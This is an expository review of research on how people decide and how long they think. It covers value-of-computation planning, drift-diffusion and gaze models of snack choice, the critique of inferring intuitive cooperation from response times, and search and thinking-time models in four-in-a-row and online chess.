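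The researchers compared the clicks with those of an optimal planner, which uses the value of computation: how much a decision is expected to improve if more thinking is done first. Suppose only two locations are left to choose between. One is known to hold +5 and the other is worth 0 on average, so without another click the best choice is the +5. Clicking on the other location would change that choice only if it revealed +10, which has a one in four chance and would gain 5 points. The click is therefore worth 1.25 points, and the planner should make it only if the penalty for the wait is smaller than that. If the known location held +10, no click could help. The full model also counts the value of clicks that might follow, and its main adjustable number is the penalty for each click.

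Its competitors included random clicking, a planner that considers only one click at a time, and 48 heuristic models. The heuristic models combined three search orders with various rules for ignoring routes or stopping. Breadth-first search reveals all the nearest locations before going deeper, depth-first search follows one route to its end, and best-first search continues along whichever route looks best so far. The researchers fitted each model to some of a person's trials and tested its predictions on the others.

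In the first experiment, with 95 participants, 81.5% of clicks were on a route that was currently the best, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. People earned only 0.92 points less per trial than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made. The optimal model best predicted the clicks of the group as a whole. For individuals, it was the best model for 45 people, while a best-first model was best for 41 and some other model for 9. Best-first search is nearly optimal in that web, so these results disagree less than the counts suggest.

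The next experiments varied where the large rewards could appear, so that the models would predict different behaviour. When only the first location on each route could hold a large reward, people searched breadth-first, and when only the last could, they searched depth-first. When participants could click anywhere and the largest rewards lay at the end, they usually clicked on a final location first. No single search order explains all of these results. The optimal model predicted behaviour better than the heuristics in seven of the eight environments tested, but it underestimated how strongly people preferred to work forwards. With equal rewards throughout, 92.4% of clicks followed a location already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model.

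Each click is an intermediate step in choosing a route, but it is also a choice in itself, and the optimal model doesn't explain how people make it. Finding the exact best click means solving a problem with more than four billion possible states of knowledge, which nobody does in their head. The short-sighted planner is simpler, but it predicted people's clicks poorly. The optimal model therefore represents the process of choosing a route, but only the outcome of choosing each click.

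### Does clicking change the process?

Looking up information takes almost no effort when a glance is enough, but more when it requires a click and a wait. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* objects to Mouselab because this added effort can change how people process information. There is some evidence that the method affects the results. In the older studies that Brandstätter and colleagues reviewed, spoken reports gave the most evidence of comparing attributes, Mouselab gave the least, and eye tracking fell in between. Small details of the display may matter too. Pachur and colleagues found far less searching within gambles than the 2008 Mouselab study had, and suggest that a line between the two gambles in the earlier display may have encouraged such searching.

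Callaway and colleagues accept that clicking may change how people plan. Their display also keeps revealed rewards in view, so participants don't have to remember them as they would when planning a few moves ahead in their heads. In the method's defence, they point out that people worked forwards even when the task didn't reward it, which suggests a habit from ordinary planning. The safest conclusions come from comparing people who use the same display. Having to open boxes may make everyone look ahead less, but that wouldn't explain why trained bargainers looked ahead and untrained ones didn't, or why people changed their search order when the rewards moved.

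### Whether a theory of choice needs process data

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer object to testing economic theories with evidence about mental processes. They argue that these theories are about choices, not what happens in the brain. Saying that a person maximizes utility means only that their choices are consistent in certain ways. If so, only people's choices can refute the theory, not evidence that they don't multiply or reason backwards.

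This is a good defence of expected utility theory as an outcome-level model. It doesn't protect the priority heuristic, which was proposed as a description of the process and can be tested as one. Process data can still be useful to economists, because a theory about the process can predict choices that they would otherwise miss. A lesson in backward induction cut bargainers' offers to a robot from $1.84 to $1.22. A theory that bargainers already know the equilibrium but dislike unfairness gives no reason to expect that drop. The offers are choices, so they count as evidence even by Gul and Pesendorfer's standard.

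## Choosing between snacks: one model for choice, time and gaze

The priority heuristic predicts which problems should take longer, but not how long each will take. The drift-diffusion model, which dates from the 1960s, predicts both choices and response times from the same few numbers. It is the best-known evidence accumulation model of choices between two options.

Suppose someone is choosing between crisps on the left and chocolate on the right. In the model, a running total of evidence starts at zero. Evidence for the crisps raises it and evidence for the chocolate lowers it. The person takes the crisps if the total reaches an upper bound, +*a*, and the chocolate if it reaches a lower bound, −*a*. The total moves at an average rate μ, called the drift, which is far from zero when the person likes one snack much more and close to zero when they like both about equally. Random noise of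 size σ also pushes the total up and down. Ignoring the bounds, after time *t* the drift has moved the total by μ*t* and the noise has typically moved it by σ√*t*. The effect of the drift grows faster than that of the noise, so waiting improves the decision, and a person whose bounds are farther from zero is slower but more accurate.

The model gives simple formulas for both measurements, which Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, present in a slightly different form:

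probability of reaching +*a* first = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μ*a*/σ²))

mean decision time = (*a*/μ) tanh(*a*μ/σ²)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When the drift is strong, tanh is close to 1 and the decision time is about *a*/μ, the distance to the bound divided by the speed. As the drift approaches zero, the decision time approaches *a*²/σ², the average time noise alone takes to reach a bound. The response time also includes a residual time for seeing the options and pressing a button.

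The table applies the formulas to values that researchers estimated from people's real choices between snacks. The people had first rated how much they would like to eat each snack. The bound is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each millisecond, and each point of difference between the ratings adds 0.0002 per millisecond to the drift.

| Difference in rating | Chance of choosing the better snack | Mean decision time |
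|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better snack) | 2.50 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 2.31 seconds |
| 5 | 99% | 0.99 seconds |

### What the times add

We can't infer the drift, the bound and the noise separately from choices alone, because the first formula depends only on μ*a*/σ². Suppose a second person's bound is half as high and their drift is twice as strong. When two snacks differ by one point, this person also picks the better one 73% of the time, but takes 0.58 seconds instead of 2.31. The second person is less cautious and has clearer evidence than the first, but an outcome-level model would describe both as equally sensitive to value. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) makes the same point about models of learning from rewards: the quantity that a choice-only model treats as sensitivity to reward is proportional to caution in a drift-diffusion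 model.

Even with response times, the data don't determine the scale of the model's parameters. Doubling the drift, the bound and the noise together changes neither choices nor times, so researchers fix one of the three. *CogFormer* (2026) sets the noise to 1, which it calls a standard constraint, and the snack study set the bound to 1.

Palmer and colleagues tested how tightly the model links response times to choices. Observers watched a cloud of dots, some moving together to the left or right and the rest moving at random, and reported the direction as soon as they had decided. The researchers assumed that drift was proportional to the share of dots moving together, and that this share affected nothing else in the model. With the noise set to 1, the gap between the slowest and fastest average times then equals *a*². If the average time is 1,000 milliseconds for purely random dots and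 400 for the clearest motion, *a*² is 600 milliseconds and the residual time is 400.

The accuracy data then nearly determine the average response times. If people judge a motion correctly 75% of the time, the model predicts an average time 91% of the way from the fastest average to the slowest, or about 946 milliseconds in this example. Palmer and colleagues found that the model accounted for speed and accuracy together, both when they varied the motion and when they told people to favour one over the other. Unlike Pylyshyn's imagined machine, the model derives speed and accuracy from the same running total.

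This is good evidence for accumulation of some kind, given the restrictions on drift and noise, which matter for the reasons Jones and Dzhafarov gave. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues compared the drift-diffusion model with five others and showed that all but one of the five reduce to it at the settings where they perform best. The drift-diffusion model is the fastest possible decision rule for a given accuracy, a result that goes back to statistical methods developed during the Second World War for deciding when to stop collecting data. Several different mechanisms could therefore look like drift-diffusion simply because they work well.

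### Adding gaze

People choosing between two snacks usually look back and forth between them. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, added this to the model by assuming that a person gives less weight to whichever item they are not looking at. If *L* and *R* are the values of the left and right items, the total moves towards the left bound at an average rate of

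*d*(*L* − θ*R*)

while the person looks left, and towards the right bound at *d*(*R* − θ*L*) while they look right. The number *d* sets the speed and θ is the discount. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference and this is the ordinary model. If θ is 0, the person ignores the other item completely.

The researchers asked 39 Caltech students not to eat for three hours before the experiment. The students rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks that they hadn't rated negatively. They could take as long as they liked, and a camera tracked their eyes. At the end they had to eat the snack they had picked in one randomly selected choice, which gave them a reason to choose what they wanted.

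The best-fitting θ for the group was 0.3. With two snacks both rated 5, the total then drifts towards the left bound at 3.5*d* while the person looks left, and equally fast towards the right bound while they look right. If the left snack is rated only 3 and the right one is still rated 5, the total drifts left at 1.5*d* while the person looks left. If the left snack is rated only 1, the total drifts right even while the person looks left.

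The fit was significantly better than with θ at 0 or 1. When the researchers fitted each student separately, 35 of the 39 had a θ below 1, which supports a discount, but the average was 0.52, so the size of the discount is less certain than its existence.

Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to the even-numbered trials and checked its predictions on the odd-numbered ones. The model predicts that people will usually choose the item they looked at last, unless it is much worse than the other, because the total moves towards the bound for the item they are looking at. It also predicts that the last look will be shorter than the middle ones, because reaching a bound cuts it off. Both predictions held. People were also more likely to choose an item the longer they had looked at it compared with the other, even after the researchers corrected for the ratings. The ordinary model, with θ at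 1, predicts no such effect.

Some results supported the model less clearly. First looks were also shorter than middle ones, which the researchers hadn't expected and added to the simulations afterwards. The model predicts that someone who has looked longer at one snack will need a longer last look at the other before choosing it, but the evidence for this was borderline. In the corrected comparison of looking times, the model predicted the right direction but still differed significantly from the data, though by much less than the rival models.

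The model predicts the choice and the response time, but it takes gaze as an input rather than predicting it. The simulations alternated gaze between the two snacks, started on the left 74% of the time, as the students did, and drew the length of each look from the recorded data.

### Does looking change the choice?

People may look longer at a snack because they already favour it. Krajbich and colleagues tested a model based on this idea, in which gaze does not affect the evidence but looks last longer when the evidence favours the item in view. The model reproduced the link between looking time and choice only with settings that produced far too many looks. They tested only one simple version, and said their data were not enough to establish that looking affects choice.

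Experiments that control gaze are better evidence that looking affects choice. Krajbich and colleagues cite two earlier studies that shifted people's choices by changing how long they looked at each option. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, manipulated attention in a perceptual task and found biases in the direction the model predicts. These experiments show that looking can change a choice, but not how much of the link between gaze and choice arises this way when people look freely.

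The model predicts that gaze has the reverse effect when the options are unpleasant, so people should be less likely to choose an item the longer they look at it. If both items are worth −5 and θ is 0.3, for example, looking left gives a drift of −3.5*d*, away from the left item. Studies reviewed in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* found this reversal, which counts against the simpler idea that people drift towards whatever they are looking at.

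Value can also guide gaze. *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes* reports that value biased where monkeys looked. It also reports that where they looked still helped predict their choice after the researchers accounted for value, so gaze seems to influence choice too.

*Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* explains this by assuming that people are unsure how much they would enjoy each item, and that every moment of looking gives them another noisy estimate. The best item to look at is the one for which another estimate is most likely to improve the choice, so the value of computation applies here too. With two good snacks and one bad one, another look at the bad one would rarely change the choice. A sensible chooser therefore looks mostly at items that seem good but whose value is still uncertain.

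This kind of account could also explain the gaze bias without discounting the item out of view. Suppose someone expects a typical snack to be worth 0, and gives that expectation as much weight as a single look. Two snacks are both worth 5. After one look at the first, their estimate of its value averages 2.5. After three looks at the second, their estimate averages 3.75, so they tend to choose the snack they looked at more. If both snacks were worth −5, the estimates would average −2.5 and −3.75, and the person would tend to avoid the one they looked at more. Both effects match the evidence. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* also proposes that uncertainty causes the bias.

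*Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* calculated the best way to divide attention in the snack task and simulated it. Like people, the simulated chooser was faster and more often right when the snacks' values were further apart. But as the difference grew, people's response times fell in roughly a straight line, while the simulated times followed a curve. Like the optimal planner in the spider-web experiments, this model explains why people look where they do more convincingly than it explains how they work out where to look.

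### Fast cooperation

Response times are easy to misread without a model like this. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) asked in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* whether people cooperate by instinct and become selfish when they stop to think. In their main game, four people each get 40 units of money and decide how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally, so each unit contributed returns half a unit to every player. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but any one player earns more by keeping their own money. People who decided faster contributed more, and the researchers concluded that cooperation is intuitive.

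Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that people are also fast when they strongly prefer one option. The figures for snacks show how this can mislead. If half of an experiment's choices favoured the selfish option by 5 points and the other half favoured the generous option by 1, a single drift-diffusion process would make selfish choices in 1.27 seconds on average and generous ones in 2.30. The generous choices would look carefully considered because they would come almost entirely from the close decisions. If the experimenter swapped the 5 and the 1, generosity would look instinctive instead.

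The same thing happened in real data. In one experiment, 25 people chose between ways of dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but people chose selfishly 64% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option, the difference in time disappeared. In another experiment, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later. Immediate and delayed choices took about equally long across all 216 problems. Immediate choices were significantly faster in the 140 problems where the immediate sum was relatively attractive, so a researcher who saw only those problems might have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

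They then repeated the contribution game with 175 people and three different returns on each unit contributed. The table compares the faster and slower halves of the participants.

| Return to each player per unit | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (original game) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The difference was not statistically significant in the original game, but it was in the other two, in opposite directions. If fast decisions revealed an instinct to cooperate, the faster half should have contributed more in all three games. This is strong evidence against inferring intuition from speed, but it doesn't rule out an intuitive process. *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary by Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), describes such processes, without reference to speed, as ones that a stimulus triggers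 automatically.

Rand and colleagues had also forced some people to decide quickly and others to wait, which is a better test because the experimenter controls the time. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 repetitions of that experiment. The repetitions involved 3,596 people in 12 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*. With everyone included, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, whereas the same calculation on the original data shows them contributing 8.6 points more.

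Among people who obeyed the time limits, however, those under pressure contributed 10.37 points more. But 65.9% of the people under pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the others answered too early. The restricted comparison is therefore between the fastest third of one group and nearly all of the other, which brings back the problem that people who decide quickly may differ from those who don't. If the deadline had raised contributions by 10 points among those who met it and had no effect on the rest, the difference with everyone included should have been about 3.5 points.

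Other evidence is also mostly negative. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, in *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, combined 82 experiments with 29,087 participants. Encouraging intuition had a small overall effect, but this depended on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion. *Altruism, fast and slow* covers 22 studies of altruism with more than 12,000 people and estimates that the effect is very close to zero. At least one later experiment, redesigned so that most people met the deadline, found more cooperation under time pressure. There may be an effect in some settings, but the original correlation between speed and giving is not good evidence for it.

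### Accumulation inside neural networks

Several research groups have built neural networks that take a variable time to decide, as people do. In most of them accumulation is part of the design, so finding an accumulator inside them would be no surprise. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) follows two such networks from 2024, RTNet and RTify. RTNet processes an image repeatedly with slightly different weights and adds up the results until one answer reaches a threshold. RTify attaches an accumulator to an existing network and can adjust it to match human response times. The network in *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (2025) learns its task from experience, but its built-in structure provably stays close to a drift-diffusion model.

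Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, didn't build one in. Their network received the moving dots frame by frame and at each frame could answer "left", answer "right" or wait. It received 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.1 for answering when the dots weren't moving. It was trained without any data on human choices or response times. The network was recurrent, meaning one of its layers passes information from each frame to the next. Its response time was the number of frames it received before answering, not a separate output.

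Like people and monkeys, the trained networks were faster and more accurate when the motion was clearer. A network could show this pattern without accumulating evidence across frames, by judging each frame separately and answering as soon as one looked extreme enough. Clearer motion produces extreme frames more often, so this rule also gives faster and more accurate answers.

Wispinski and colleagues therefore looked at accuracy and at the activations. The networks exceeded 80.3% correct, the limit for any method that uses a single frame. In an early part of the network, about 75% of units followed the motion in the current frame. In the recurrent layer, the activity of 72.9% of units built up over time, and faster when the motion was clearer, much as it does in neurons in the part of a monkey's brain that researchers associate with accumulating evidence. The activity of some units also seemed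 to reach a threshold just before the network answered.

Like a probe, these measurements can't establish that the network's answer depends on the running total, but comparisons with altered networks help. Networks without the recurrent connections appeared to answer from a single extreme frame. Networks trained only on noiseless dots kept those connections but on average did no better than the single-frame limit. Accumulation appeared when the task was noisy and the network could carry information forward.

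Training on human response times wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. A network that received the whole clip at once could estimate what share of the dots moved together and convert that into the average time for that level of difficulty, with something like the formula Palmer and colleagues fitted. It wouldn't have to add up evidence to a bound. To predict which of two equally difficult clips took longer, it would need to follow the noise in the individual frames, and a running total would then be much more useful.

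## Four-in-a-row and online chess: why some moves take longer

The drift-diffusion model suits choices between two things that a person can see. A board game player may have dozens of possible moves, and the value of each depends on what the opponent does next. Researchers have two kinds of explanation for why some moves take longer than others. A process-level account describes how a player searches through possible moves, and predicts long thinking times where the search is long. A goal-level account, which belongs to what Marr called the computational level, leaves out the steps and identifies where more thinking would help most. The most detailed process-level account concerns four-in-a-row, and the largest test of a goal-level account uses online chess.

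### A search model of four-in-a-row

Four-in-a-row is a larger version of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which play can continue, so nobody can consider them all. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of how people choose their moves.

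The model starts by quickly scoring a position. It counts useful patterns, such as two or three pieces in a line that still has room for four, and multiplies each count by a weight. It adds up the player's weighted counts, subtracts the opponent's and gives a bonus for pieces near the centre. For example, if a pair is worth 1 point and a three is worth 4, a player with two pairs facing an opponent with one three scores −2 before the bonus.

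The model then looks further ahead using best-first search, the method many people seemed to follow in the spider-web experiments. Suppose Black's two most promising moves score 2.3 and 1.8. The model first examines White's replies to the 2.3 move and finds one that leaves Black with only 0.3. White would choose that reply, so the model lowers the move's score to 0.3 and turns to the 1.8 move. It also discards any move that scores far below the best alternative, which saves work but can make the model miss a winning sequence that starts badly. After each round of search, the model stops if it has proved how the game will end, and otherwise stops with a fixed probability. It then plays the move with the highest score.

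Without randomness, the model would make too few human mistakes. The researchers therefore added random noise to every score and had the model occasionally make a completely random move. They also made it ignore some patterns at random before each search, as a person might fail to notice them.

Forty people played each other without a time limit. For each person, the researchers estimated the model's ten parameters from some of the moves and used them to predict the rest. The model predicted 40.8% of moves correctly, far more than chance. Comparisons with 22 alternative models showed that it needed both the search and the ignored patterns. In one position, the full model chose a move that draws only through a forced sequence of ten moves, while the version without the search chose a losing move. The version without the ignored patterns could not explain why people sometimes fail to complete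 or block a line of four.

The researchers also showed 30 observers short clips of games and asked whether people or computers were playing. They were right only 55.4% of the time. Every clip played at 1.8 seconds per move, so the observers could not use thinking times as a clue. Like the other results so far, this one concerns only which moves the model makes.

### Predicting thinking times and gaze

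Although the model works in steps, the version fitted to people's moves mostly can't predict their thinking times. It stops at random, so it searches for about as long in an easy position as in a hard one, unless it proves the result. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore added a rule that ends the search when searching further is unlikely to change the move. They kept the parameter values they had estimated from each person's moves and used the size of the search in each position to predict how long the person would take.

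The average correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.351, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation. This is close to the evidence Pylyshyn wanted, because the steps that choose the move also produce the predicted time. But the prediction depends on a stopping rule that the researchers added for this purpose, and they can't tell from people's moves exactly when the rule should stop the search. Simpler habits, such as answering an obvious threat at once, could also produce part of the correlation.

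It is also unclear how long each step should take. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, review brain recordings of people simulating sequences of events. Some show gaps of 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, while others show a slower process of about 800 milliseconds per step. A search of ten steps could therefore take less than half a second or about eight seconds. The model can still predict which positions should take longer, but the number of steps alone is not enough to predict how many seconds they will take.

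When the computer played against people, it needed only a fraction of a second to choose a move, but the researchers made it wait. The pause was artificial, as the 30 seconds in Turing's example may have been, but it was longer after a longer search.

The researchers also tracked the eyes of ten players. The time each player spent looking at each empty square correlated with how often the model's search visited it, with an average correlation of 0.535. Moves up to seven steps ahead in the model's main line helped predict where people looked, although the first few helped most. Some of this match may arise because people look at the busy part of the board, where most good moves are, whether or not they are searching.

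The gaze records are more informative about mistakes. The researchers examined positions where a player missed a move predicted by the version of the model that ignores no patterns. In most of the examples they show, the player never looked at the square for that move. This suggests that the player failed to notice the move rather than considered and rejected it, which the researchers could not have learned from the played move alone.

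People may overlook moves less randomly than the model does. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* describes an experiment in which people played similar games and could try out moves on a spare board before committing to one. They tried few moves and concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had made possible, so they tended to miss the opponent's winning moves. The spare board makes the search visible, but it may also change how people search, as the boxes in Mouselab may.

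### More time and more practice

If the model measures how much people think, its estimate of how far they look ahead should fall when they have less time. Van Opheusden and colleagues tested this with 30 people who had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, depending on the game. Planning depth, the length of the model's predicted sequence of moves by both players, rose with the time limit. The researchers estimated planning depth only from people's moves, so its rise is good evidence that it reflects something about how much people think.

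But people did not play better with more time. According to the fitted model, they ignored more patterns at the longest time limit, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead. This may be true, but it is odd that people would notice less when they had more time, and the explanation comes from the same fit it is meant to explain.

Another 30 people practised over five sessions and improved by about 90 points on the Elo scale, a rating system on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. The researchers attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns. The players also became slightly faster. A practised player may therefore search further in less time, so a shorter thinking time does not necessarily mean less search when comparing players of different skill. Planning depth also increased with experience among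 1,000 users of a mobile phone version.

Planning depth increased with practice under a range of stopping rules, but the exact depth is less certain. The model fits people best when it looks four to six moves ahead, which is further than players report. One reason is that the model stops searching at random, so it often continues long after the choice is settled. The estimated depth is lower with the stopping rule used to predict thinking times, but it's not possible to tell from players' moves how much lower, just as it's not possible to tell from choices between snacks how cautious someone is.

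### Networks that predict moves better

A model that doesn't describe a search can predict moves more accurately than one that does. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) trained 25 neural networks on moves from the mobile phone game. The full data set contained nearly 11 million games by 1.2 million people. Each network received only the board and gave a probability for every empty square. The researchers made the networks larger until further increases barely improved the predictions.

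The largest network predicted 41.71% of moves in games it had not seen, and the search model predicted 34.88%. The search model's score was lower than its 40.8% in the laboratory because the researchers used one set of parameters for everybody instead of fitting each person separately, and because the players were different. Since the networks had stopped improving, the best one's score gives a rough upper limit on how well any model could do with the same information.

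The network's better predictions show that the search model is missing something, but they don't mean that people choose moves without searching, because the network is an outcome-level model. Comparing the two models is more useful than listing the search model's errors, because many of those errors are moves that nobody could have predicted. When the network predicts a person's move and the search model doesn't, the move probably follows a pattern that the search model leaves out.

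In one such pattern, the search model often attacked when it should have blocked an immediate loss, while people and the network usually blocked. The model gave the attacking moves such high scores that it discarded the block before examining it. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma gave the opponent's immediate threats their own weight, which improved the predictions. They also added a preference for opening in the corners, which many users had for no strategic reason. Together, the two changes closed only about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network, measured by the probability each gave to people's actual moves. A third change, which gave value to some lines with no room left for four, did not improve the predictions further.

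This is a good use for a network that predicts behaviour without explaining it. These networks predict only moves, but others, including some trained on chess, also predict thinking times.

### The benefit of thinking in online chess

Chess is much harder to model than four-in-a-row. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues write that there is still no process-level theory of how people plan in chess. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) asked whether people think longer when it would help them more, a question that doesn't require such a theory.

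They used about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. Each player has a clock that runs during their own turns, and a player whose clock reaches zero loses. Some games start with 60 seconds on each clock and others with up to 30 minutes, and some add a few seconds after every move. The researchers left out the first moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and the last moves of very long games.

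In their click experiments, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, could calculate the value of computation because they had designed the rewards. Nobody can do the same for chess, so Russek and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish. They treated the move it prefers after looking one move ahead as the one a person would choose without planning. They treated its evaluation after looking 15 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, as the truth. At that depth it plays better than a grandmaster. The benefit of computation is then

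(value of the best move after a deep search) − (value of the best move after a shallow search),

where the deep search supplies both values. They are chances of winning, from 0 to 1, ignoring the clocks.

In one position, Black's queen can capture a pawn, and Stockfish ranks this move best after a shallow search. A deeper search shows that the capture takes the queen too far from Black's king. White can then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate with the queen and knight. Black can prevent this by offering to exchange queens instead. If Black would have a 50% chance of winning after the exchange and no chance after the capture, the benefit of computation is 0.5. In another position, both searches rank the same rook capture best, so the benefit is 0.

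In all 11 types of game, players took longer when the benefit was greater. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move increased by about 0.67 seconds in 60-second games and 6.7 seconds in 600-second games, which is about 1.1% of the starting time in each case. That is a lot for one move, since a player who makes 40 moves in a 60-second game has an average of 1.5 seconds for each.

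The large data set makes the average relationship very clear, but individual moves are still hard to predict. Within one player's moves in a single game, the correlation between time and benefit was mostly about 0.1 to 0.2. It was higher for stronger players, though the researchers describe the difference as modest. This difference might have arisen because Stockfish's first choice resembles what a strong player sees at a glance, so they replaced it with the choice of a network trained to imitate weaker players. Skill still had the same effect.

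### Knowing when to think

A player could not use this measure to decide whether to search, because knowing how much a deep search would improve the move requires already knowing the better move. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected benefit, which allows for the player's uncertainty. They took the five moves that Stockfish ranked highest after a shallow search and assumed that the player's beliefs about each move's true value follow a normal distribution centred on the shallow evaluation. The distribution is wider when the deep and shallow evaluations are further apart.

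Suppose two moves seem to give winning chances of 0.52 and 0.50, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.20. The second move could easily turn out to be much better, and finding out which move is better would improve the player's chances by about 0.10 on average. If the standard deviations were only 0.02, the expected gain would be about 0.004, even though the estimates themselves are the same.

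The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the true benefit. In one endgame position, a shallow search rates a king move slightly above the alternatives, and a deep search shows that it is the only move that stops White's plan. The true benefit of searching is zero because the top-rated move doesn't change, but a player couldn't know that in advance. In positions where the true benefit was zero, players still took longer when the expected benefit was higher.

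This is a more plausible account of what players respond to, but it still doesn't describe what they do. The calculation bases how uncertain the player should be on the result of the deep search, which no player could know before searching. Russek and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether or how people estimate the benefit. They also treat planning as all or nothing, although real players probably think a little and then decide whether to continue.

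Several processes could produce the same relationship. A player who searches until another look seems unlikely to change the move, as in the four-in-a-row model, would take longer in many positions where the benefit is high. So would a player who has learned to pay attention to exposed kings and possible sacrifices. Neither would have to calculate the value of thinking. The chess results therefore support the claim that players use their time sensibly on average, but they don't show which of these processes players use. Any good process-level model should reproduce these results.

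### What a second costs

Thinking also uses up time that the player could spend on later moves. Many models of decision-making use people's behaviour to estimate how much this loss matters, but Russek and colleagues could measure it separately. They grouped positions by how much time the player had left and how good the position was, then counted how often players in each group went on to win. The loss from spending 20 seconds is the drop in the chance of winning between two groups that have equally good positions but differ by 20 seconds in time left.

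The cost rose faster and faster as a player spent more time, and it was higher for players with less time left. A simple formula with both properties is

cost = *a*(*t*/*T*)^*b*,

where *t* is the time spent, *T* is the time left, and *a* and *b* are constants, with *b* above 1. A player should spend no more time than the benefit justifies. If *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and the player has 60 seconds left, a benefit of 0.01 justifies up to 6 seconds, because (6/60)² is 0.01. A benefit of 0.04 justifies up to 12 seconds, so four times the benefit justifies only twice the time. With 120 seconds left, both limits double.

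Real thinking times had a similar shape. They rose steeply at first as the benefit increased, then more slowly, and were longer in games with more time. Calculations using the measured costs instead of this formula gave the same general pattern. To convert those results into average times, the researchers also had to assume how long each search would take. They used Stockfish's search times multiplied by 20,000, so the similar shape is more meaningful than any particular number of seconds.

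A levelling-off could have other causes. In many tasks, response times rise more and more slowly as the number of options increases, a pattern known as Hick's law. Russek and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the need to save time also explains why people think longer in slower games.

Players departed from the model in two ways. The model implies that they should speed up steadily as their clocks run down, but the time left affected them less than predicted, and their slowest moves came in the middle of the game rather than at the start. This may be because they had prepared their opening moves, which Stockfish had to work out. The model also implies that only the time left should matter, not the time a player started with. But players with the same time left, in equally good positions and with the same benefit from thinking, moved at different speeds in different types of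 game. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical pace for each type of game, in which case they are partly following a habit rather than weighing up each position.

### Why longer thinking goes with worse moves

In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2023) analyzed millions of Lichess moves and found that longer thinking went with worse moves, although one might expect it to improve them. Each extra second a player spent on a move was associated with a position 0.0375 pawns worse in 3-minute games and 0.0230 pawns worse in 5-minute games, according to Stockfish, a chess program that measures advantages in pawns.

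Slower moves can be worse on average even when extra thinking helps, because people spend more time on hard positions. Suppose that someone spends 2 seconds on easy moves and loses 0.1 pawns on average, but spends 10 seconds on hard moves and loses 0.6. If each extra second improves a hard move by 0.03 pawns, they would have lost 0.84 pawns on average by deciding the hard moves in 2 seconds, so the extra time helped.

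Separating the effect of time from the effect of difficulty requires a reason for longer thinking that is unrelated to the position. Howard used the game's time limit. Players took about 1.7 seconds longer per move in 5-minute games than in 3-minute games, and their moves were slightly better, by about 0.05 pawns. Dividing the improvement by the extra time gives a gain of 0.0306 pawns per second. This method, called instrumental variables, assumes that positions are equally hard in both types of game. That is plausible because Howard compared the same player at the same point in the game, but it isn't certain, because opponents also have more time to create difficult positions in the longer games.

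A gain of this size would be easy to miss in a small experiment, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that 30 four-in-a-row players did no better with more time. The same selection effect may appear whenever people choose how long to think. Someone who looked only at the raw chess times might conclude that players should trust their first instinct, much as the speed of some generous decisions made cooperation look intuitive.

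Studying a single position also removes differences in difficulty. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) examines two that each occurred more than 12,000 times. Deep search improved the chance of winning by about 0.15 in one position but didn't change the best move in the other. Players with more time on their clocks thought longer in both, but the increase was much larger where deep search helped. Their moves improved only in that position, and the improvement soon levelled off.

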